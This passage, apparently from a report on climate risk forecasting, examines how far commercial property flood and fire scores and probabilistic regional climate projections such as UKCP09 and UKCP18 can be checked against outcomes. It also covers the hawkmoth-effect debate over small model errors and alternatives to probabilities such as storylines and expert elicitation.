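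| Chegwidden and colleagues: fire risk rising by 2100 | 128 Californian post offices | 30% of sites for Jupiter, 33% for XDI, 12% for both |
| Chegwidden and colleagues: coastal flood risk rising by 2100 | 90 sites in New York City | 53% for Jupiter, 23% for XDI, 21% for both |
| GARP: damage from a 1-in-200-year flood | 100 properties, 8 companies | Correlations between companies of 0.2 to 0.9 |
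| Steinberg: any water in a 1-in-100-year flood | 11 road sites, 6 companies | Agreement no better than chance |

The 24% overlap for Los Angeles is easy to misread because both models show most of the county staying dry. First Street's map puts 495,000 of the county's 9.1 million people in the flood zone, and the researchers' map puts 425,000 there. If the overlap is 24% for people as well as for land, about 178,000 people are in both zones. Someone in First Street's zone then has a 36% chance of being in the researchers' zone, compared with about 5% for the average resident. The scores contain information, but not enough to determine whether a particular house is at risk.

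The two companies' 12% overlap in fire risk is barely better than the roughly 10% expected if they had picked their sites independently. For coastal flooding, the 21% overlap is nearly the maximum possible, since XDI found rising risk at only 23% of the sites.

Steinberg's counting method partly explains his result. He counted a site as flooded if a company forecast any depth above zero, so a forecast of one millimetre disagreed with a forecast of none. His sample of eleven sites was also very small. If half of them really would flood, the result is compatible with each company being right about 70% of the time. Steinberg thinks differences between companies are valuable where their methods are sound. That may be true for an investor who buys several forecasts, but a homeowner usually sees only one.

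Some disagreements come from how models represent local features such as levees and drains. The version of First Street's model that Schubert and colleagues tested calculated flooding on a grid of 30-metre cells, which are wider than most levees, and estimated how well city drains work. The researchers' own most detailed model included 153,280 street drains. In the urban area they examined, First Street's zone for the rarer flood was about three times as large as theirs, but its zone for the more common flood was only 0.6 times as large. Other disagreements come from the estimates of global warming. GARP asked the companies to assume the same very high emissions, but their figures for warming by 2100 ranged from 3.2 to 5.7 °C.

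The companies dispute what such comparisons prove. Karl Mallon of XDI told Insurance Journal (2024) that large differences suggest the companies are measuring different things, since one may count grass fires and another may not. Josh Hacker of Jupiter disputed that private models are black boxes and said his company works with outside experts to validate its results. Jeremy Porter of First Street told Smart Cities Dive that the Los Angeles researchers' model was different, not necessarily more accurate, and that they had used an old version of First Street's model. These are fair points, and Chegwidden and colleagues note that two of the Los Angeles researchers have a stake in a rival flood company. But when two flood maps contradict each other about a street, at least one is wrong, and comparing them cannot show which.

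### Checks against claims and fires

Pooled insurance claims are the best test so far. Dusseau and colleagues compared models with the claims paid by the US National Flood Insurance Program from 1978 to 2024, after adjusting for inflation and growth. The three models the programme uses to set prices gave an average yearly loss of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, compared with $1.74 in the claims, a difference of less than 4%. The modelled figure excludes floods rarer than about once in 150 years, because the record is too short to include them.

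The data are too noisy to show that the models are as accurate as this match suggests. The models' own yearly losses have a standard deviation of about $5.4 billion, so an average over 47 years has a standard error of roughly $0.8 billion, or 35% of the average claims of $2.3 billion. A record of that length can reveal an error of a factor of two, but not one of 20%. The companies probably also had access to much of the claims record when they built their models, so the test is partly a hindcast.

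First Street's estimated losses in official flood zones were 1.5 times the average of the other models, and its estimate for single-family homes nationwide was 2.9 times one competitor's. A Florida model from Karen Clark & Company estimated losses at about one-thirteenth of another company's figure. An accurate total can also hide large local errors. Across ZIP codes, the losses from one of three Florida models explained only 10 to 47% of the variation in another's. In some ZIP codes, one model estimated almost no loss and another estimated nearly $100 per $1,000 of cover.

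First Street made its own check for the city of Los Angeles and found that its map matched past federal flood claims slightly better than the researchers' map did. Brett Sanders, one of the researchers, objected that many Californians with federal flood insurance live outside flood zones and buy it partly to cover mudslides. The city also hasn't had a severe flood for a long time, so the most important check, comparing each map with such a flood, hasn't been possible.

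The January 2025 Los Angeles fires provided a test of fire scores. The data company Cotality found that 75% of the buildings inside the Eaton Fire's perimeter had low to moderate wildfire scores, according to Insurance Journal's *Most Losses in Destructive Eaton Fire Tied to Conflagration Hazard, Report Shows* (2025). A separate score, for fire spreading from building to building, was very high for 84% of the buildings that the fire damaged or destroyed. Insurance Edge's *Some reflections on the wildfires one year on* (2026) reports that another company, ZestyAI, identified 3,045 properties in the fire zones that its model had rated riskier than the federal index did. First Street's founder, Matthew Eby, told USC Dornsife that his company's data had proved highly accurate.

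All three companies were judging their own products after the fires. Counting the burned homes that had high scores is also only half of a test, because a model that rated every home in the county as dangerous would have given every burned home a high score. We need to know how many homes with high scores did not burn. We need these counts over many fires, because thousands of homes burned in the same wind are closer to one case than to thousands, as with neighbouring rain gauges in one storm.

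Other impact forecasts are easier or harder to test:

| Forecast | Can anyone test it? |
|---|---|
| River flow, given measured rain | Yes, every day at each gauge |
| Average yearly loss of a national insurance pool | Yes, but only large errors show up within 50 years |
| Which homes in a city will flood or burn | Yes, if companies archive their scores before the event |
| The 1% yearly chance of a flood at one house | No, because even 100 dry years would have a 37% chance |
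| The cost of floods in one valley in 2060 | Only once, and only after correcting for new buildings and defences |

The correction in the last row resembles the one for emissions in old temperature projections. Someone in 2060 would have to rerun the original model with the buildings and levees that the valley turned out to have. That requires companies to keep their old models working, which few customers have a reason to demand.

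### Scores on home listings

Zillow, an American property website, began showing First Street's scores on its listings in September 2024 and removed them in late 2025. RISMedia's *Zillow removes climate risk scores* (2025) reports that the California Regional Multiple Listing Service, which supplies listings to property websites, had questioned the accuracy of the flood scores. Estate agents also complained that the scores discouraged buyers. Zillow still links to First Street's website.

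The listing service objected to very high short-term flood probabilities in areas that had not flooded for 40 to 50 years, according to Briefly's *Redfin defends climate risk transparency after Zillow removes data*. The strength of this objection depends on the probability. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 64% chance of staying dry for 45 years, so a dry history is weak evidence against the score. With a 5% yearly chance, the house has only a 10% chance of staying dry that long. If the score gives a 50% chance of a flood within five years, 45 dry years would have about a 1-in-500 chance, and the score is almost certainly wrong unless conditions have changed.

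Scores influence buyers. In 2020 the property website Redfin showed flood scores to half of 17.5 million users. Among people who had been looking at homes with severe or extreme flood risk, those who saw the scores bid on homes with about 50% less risk. But *Buyers Aren't Necessarily Avoiding High Climate Risk Homes* (Meenan, 2026) reports that some buyers care more about the upfront cost than about the risk. In Insurance Journal's *Fire Danger in LA Is All Around* (2025), Eby defends publishing the scores, arguing that insurers and banks already have such estimates, so homeowners should too. RealClimate's *Who should pay?* (2025) accepts that reliability is a problem but rejects ignoring risks to keep prices high. It points to the public models that Florida and California are developing, which outsiders can inspect.

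Two states have sued First Street. Nebraska's attorney general argues that the company presents speculative flood predictions as facts, does not disclose that they are much higher than past claims and other models' predictions, and gives owners no meaningful way to dispute them (Nebraska Attorney General, *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc*, 2026). Florida sued in October 2026, alleging that flawed scores penalise homeowners (Claims Journal, *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores*, 2026).

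The evidence of inflated losses is stronger for Florida than for Nebraska. Dusseau and colleagues found that First Street's flood losses exceeded the other models' in only 17 of the 48 contiguous states, mostly on the coast. Florida was one of five states that accounted for most of the national excess. In inland states, First Street's losses were generally lower than the other models', so its estimates for Nebraska as a whole may well be too low.

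## Expert judgement and the probabilities given to the public

Governments also publish local climate probabilities, which are even harder to check than a flood score on a home listing. Forecasters who cannot check a statement against outcomes still have to tell the public how far to trust it. Some publish a probability anyway, though others refuse to.

### Likelihood and confidence at the IPCC

IPCC authors grade their findings on two scales. The likelihood scale assigns probabilities to set phrases: "virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no numbers. Authors choose a confidence level by judging how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees.

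The IPCC normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. Findings on regional rainfall seldom reach that level, because the gauge records are too short to show a trend and the models disagree about the winds. The IPCC therefore gives no likelihood for its low-confidence finding on the South American and Australian monsoons.

"Low confidence that the region will get drier" describes the evidence, and drying could still be the most probable outcome. Readers can easily mistake the phrase for a low probability. Nobody can score such a statement, because no outcome contradicts it. A set of "likely" findings can be scored, but only loosely. If 30 independent findings each had a 66% chance of being true, 15 or fewer would come true only about 5% of the time. All 30 could come true without contradicting the label, because "likely" means a probability of at least 66%.

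Some researchers object that the two scales overlap. Baldissera Pacchetti, Dessai and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the quality of state-of-the-art regional climate information*, discuss work showing that an author can raise confidence just by widening the range. For the valley in the earlier examples, an author who distrusts the models could keep the 90% range of −9% to +17% and call confidence low, or widen it to −20% to +30% and call confidence medium. Both statements describe the same knowledge, but they would lead to different storm drain designs.

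In 2013 the IPCC used expert judgement to allow for model errors in its projections of global temperature. It took the range that covered 90% of the models' results for the late century and called it only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. If the errors follow a normal curve, this is like increasing the standard deviation by up to 72%. There is much less evidence about how large such an adjustment should be for local rainfall.

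### How Britain's 2009 projections got their probabilities

The UK's 2002 climate projections gave one pattern of change, scaled up or down for each emissions scenario. But 12 climate models given the same emissions projected anything from a 60% fall in London's summer rain to a small rise. The 2009 projections, known as UKCP09, therefore gave a range of outcomes with probabilities for every 25 km square of the country, in seven overlapping 30-year periods and under three emissions scenarios (Murphy, Sexton and colleagues, 2009, *UK Climate Projections science report*). In parts of the far south of England, the central estimate for summer rain by the 2080s under medium emissions was a fall of about 40%, with a 10% chance of a fall of more than 65% and a 10% chance of a fall smaller than 6%.

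The team started with a fast version of one Met Office climate model, in which the ocean is a single layer 50 metres deep. Specialists picked 31 uncertain settings, such as how fast ice falls out of clouds, and gave a plausible range for each. Trying two values of every setting in all combinations would take about two billion runs, so the team ran 280 variants and built an emulator, a statistical model that estimates what the untried combinations would have produced. They gave more weight to the variants that best matched the recent climate and the pattern of warming over the previous 90 years.

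Changing the settings cannot reveal errors in a model's basic design, so the team also used 12 models from other centres. For each one, they found the closest Met Office variant and measured the remaining difference. They treated these 12 differences as a sample of how far the Met Office model might be from the real climate. Suppose the weighted variants project 30% less summer rain with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the 12 differences average −5 points with a standard deviation of 12. The published distribution would then be centred at −35%, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 12²), or about 19 points. The team used runs with a full ocean to estimate the timing of the changes and a regional model to add local detail.

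For Murphy and colleagues, a 10% probability measures how strongly the models, observations and expert choices support an outcome. It does not mean that the outcome happens in 10% of future climates, since there will be only one. They say that such a system, unlike a weather forecast, "cannot be verified on a large sample of past cases". The team writes in an annex to the *UK Climate Projections science report* that "direct verification of this type is impossible" for forecasts 50 years ahead. They rely instead on how well models simulate the recent climate, past changes and the weather of the coming days or months.

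Treating every value in the experts' ranges as equally probable, or widening those ranges by 15%, changed the probabilities only modestly. However, every version used the same models and would repeat their errors. The probabilities for 2010–2039 cannot be properly compared with observations until that period ends. Even then, the whole country will provide only a few independent cases, because neighbouring grid squares share the same weather.

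### The model-error objection

In *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (2015), Frigg, Smith and Stainforth argue that planners should not rely on these probabilities. They mainly criticise the use of 12 other models as a stand-in for reality. Comparing models does not reveal faults they share, such as their trouble simulating the stationary high-pressure systems that block Atlantic weather from reaching Europe. Murphy and colleagues accept this and describe their estimate of model error as a likely lower bound.

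Frigg and colleagues think the range may be in the wrong place, which would be worse than being too narrow. If the range for southern England should be centred on a 50% loss of summer rain instead of 40%, with the same spread, the chance of losing more than 65% is about 22%, more than twice the 10% risk that a water company might have prepared for.

They also criticise the starting assumption that most values in an expert's range are equally probable. Suppose ice falls through a cloud 1 km thick at between 0.5 and 2 metres per second. If every speed is equally probable, there is a 20% chance that the speed is below 0.8 metres per second. The ice takes between 500 and 2,000 seconds to fall through the cloud, and if every duration is equally probable, that chance is 50%. There is no physical reason to prefer either assumption. The team tested wider and flatter ranges, but not a change like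 this one from speed to duration.

Other evidence comes from 53 earlier variants of the Met Office model. Their simulated values for 32 climate quantities differed from the observed ones by an average of 5 to 8 standard deviations. These errors may be less serious than they sound, because a bias of 1 °C counts as 10 standard deviations if the observed quantity has a standard deviation of only 0.1 °C. They are good evidence that the model's climate differs from the real one, but weaker evidence that its projected changes are wrong.

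*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* by Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) illustrates the more general objection with an imaginary fish pond. In the example, r is the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold, and a model forecasts next week's value as 4r(1 − r). The true rule never differs from the model by more than 0.005 in a single week. The researchers took 1,024 starting values close to the true one and ran them forward under both rules. The two sets of results overlapped well after two and four weeks but hardly at all after eight, so the model's probabilities were badly misleading. Small errors in this model roughly double each week, and seven doublings turn 0.005 into 0.64, most of the possible range.

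The hawkmoth effect is the growth of forecast errors caused by small errors in a model's equations. It is named by analogy with the butterfly effect, the growth of small errors in a forecast's starting state. A forecaster can allow for the butterfly effect by starting from many slightly different states, but there is no equally simple remedy for slightly wrong equations.

### How often small errors matter

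A climate projection is more like an estimate of a pond's average fish population over many years than a forecast of its population in week eight. Two slightly different rules can give similar averages long after their weekly forecasts have diverged. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) treats the objection as an argument by analogy and looks for where the analogy with real models fails.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that, in modellers' experience, small changes to a climate model usually have little effect on the climate it simulates. They accept that there are exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy, the European weather model correctly forecast that it would come ashore near New York, while the American model sent it out to sea. Some climate models also project a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation as the world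 warms, while others with similar ocean mixing do not. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that researchers have to examine each case, and that the mathematics does not justify the critics' demand that every modeller prove small errors are harmless.

In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintain that these criticisms fail. Bschir and Braunack-Mayer argue in *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty* that the objection is overstated in general, because statisticians have many tools for handling uncertainty about models. But they think it identifies serious limits in climate science.

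For British rainfall, the evidence supports the critics. UKCP09 allows for disagreements between models, such as the one about London's summers, but it cannot allow for errors that the models share, such as their probable error in the North Atlantic jet, which affects much of Britain's winter rain. This error matters less for the temperature ranges because warming depends less on the winds. Winsberg's reply does not endorse local projections, since he later argued that climate science cannot reliably provide the regional detail that funders ask for.

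Murphy and colleagues argue, more practically, that planners already rely on uncertain forecasts of population, the economy and technology, and that the team's climate probabilities are at least as robust. That may be so, but demographers can compare their old forecasts with each new census. A reviewer of the 2015 paper suggested that the UKCP09 team knew the project's limits and had never meant its figures to support decisions directly. Frigg and colleagues replied that the project's published worked examples, on overheating in buildings, flood policy and snowfall in Snowdonia, treat the probabilities as ready to use.

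### What changed in 2018

The next British projections, UKCP18, again gave probabilities, using an updated method, and added two sets of simulations without probabilities. One has 28 simulations from global models, 15 of them variants of a newer Met Office model. The other has 12 simulations from a regional model with grid cells 12 km wide, or 2.2 km in a finer version. An engineer can use these sets to follow the daily weather through one simulated future, which they cannot do with a table of probabilities. But both sets assume very high emissions, while the probabilities cover five emissions scenarios.

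The 2018 team also warned users that the probabilities do not imply high confidence in the underlying evidence. Users therefore get a likelihood without a clear statement of confidence, whereas the IPCC's regional findings often state confidence but give no likelihood. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues consider the lack of a clear confidence statement a serious weakness, because a planner cannot tell how far the real range might extend beyond the published one. They scored each product on six criteria, from 0 (not satisfied) to 4 (fully satisfied).

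| Criterion | Probabilities | Global simulations | Regional simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Support from theory | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence of the evidence | 2 | 3 (0 for the expert judgements) | 1 |
| Number of kinds of evidence | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Thoroughness with each kind | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tests against past observations | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The probabilities scored 0 for theory mainly because the method still uses other models in place of reality, and the team did not explain how the method avoids the 2015 objection. They scored 0 for tests against observations because the team compared changes in temperature, not the temperatures themselves. Two models can warm by the same amount even if one is 3 °C colder than the other. Their snow and sea ice can then be in different places, which affects how a region responds to further warming.

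Some of the criticism is about how the project presented its results. In early 2021, a visitor to its website looking at rainfall over Leeds could highlight up to five simulations, but could not see which came from the Met Office model or compare them with observations.

The scores are themselves expert judgements, and two of the four researchers, Stainforth and Bradley, had helped write the earlier objections. The scores measure how well the team justified its projections, so a product with low scores could still be accurate. The regional simulations did best against past observations, but they depend on the global ones for the weather at their edges, and the reviewers rated their overall quality slightly lower.

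### Futures without probabilities

Theodore Shepherd, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, and others propose describing a few physically coherent futures, called storylines, without assigning them probabilities. For the valley at 2 °C of warming, the earlier calculation for changing winds gives three: 14% more rain if the winds stay the same, 9% more if they weaken slightly, and 8% less if they bring in a fifth less air. A water company can check whether its reservoirs would cope in each case without relying on an estimate of how likely each one is.

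Researchers have also built storylines of the future climate from interviews with experts. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues describe a project that combined such storylines with accounts of how society might change, then turned them into numbers for a model of river flow.

The objection to storylines is that nobody can score them. If the valley's rainfall decreases by 8%, one of the three storylines was right, but another would have been right if rainfall had increased by 14%. Without probabilities, there is no way to calculate a log score or to check whether the expected share of outcomes fell inside the set. Readers may also supply their own probabilities. Someone who treats the three futures as equally likely has assumed a one-in-three chance of a drier valley, which nobody calculated.

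Meteorologists can test part of a storyline, however. By 2060 they will know how the winds changed, so they can compare the measured rainfall with the storyline for those winds. The measured change in rainfall has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a fall of 8% from a rise of 14%, but not a rise of 9% from one of 14%. This comparison would test the link between winds and rain, but not whether the researchers had included the right winds.

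### Asking experts directly

Thompson and Smith argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions are more robust when based on the best estimate of a real quantity than when based on the best result from an imperfect simulation. In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, they propose that modellers state their own judgements of how a model relates to the real world. Suppose a model gives a 90% range for a valley, and its developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the model is badly wrong there. If it is, the range might contain the outcome only half the time. The overall chance that the range contains the outcome is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%. Nobody can verify the one-in-five figure, but stating it lets readers dispute it.

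Formal elicitation collects such judgements in a structured way. For the global simulations in UKCP18, experts followed a published procedure to give a range for each uncertain setting and the shape of the distribution within it. The organisers asked them to ignore what they knew about how the settings affected climate simulations, presumably so that the same evidence would not count twice. But the team did not name the experts or explain how it chose them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they all came from the same school of thought. Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues also cite a finding that elicitation can understate the uncertainty of a group of scientists.

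Some elicitations test the experts on questions with known answers. In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea by 2100, and gave more weight to those who had done well on the test questions. With 5 °C of warming, the median estimate was 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Such tests can expose overconfidence, but doing well on questions that can be settled now, like skill at ten-day weather forecasts, is only modest evidence of accuracy about 2100.

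Forecasting platforms and prediction markets also score people on their predictions, and they favour questions that close soon. A question about whether 2026 will be the warmest year on record suits them, but a bet placed today on a valley's average rainfall in 2041–2060 would not pay out for 34 years. A good record on short-term questions mostly shows skill at predicting El Niño and the weather.

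### Misreading the range and the middle

A wide published range still contains information, though people can misread it as a sign that scientists have no idea what will happen. The UKCP09 range for summer rain in the far south of England runs from −65% to −6%, which implies a 90% chance that summers there will be at least 6% drier. In some places the range for the warmest day of summer runs from 2.4 °C cooler to 6.8 °C hotter, with a central estimate of 2.4 °C hotter. Although this range includes zero, it implies odds of about 3 to 1 that the day will be hotter. The critics' doubts are a reason to trust these odds less, but not to assume that every outcome is equally probable.

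Treating the central estimate as a forecast is a mistake because it hides the chance of a large change. UKCP09's central estimates for yearly rainfall show very little change anywhere in the country, and a newspaper could reasonably report them as "no change". But in some places UKCP09 gives a 10% chance that rainfall will fall by more than 16%. A water company with ten such catchments should expect about one to have a fall that large, although the catchments share the same winds, so it could easily happen in several at once or in none.
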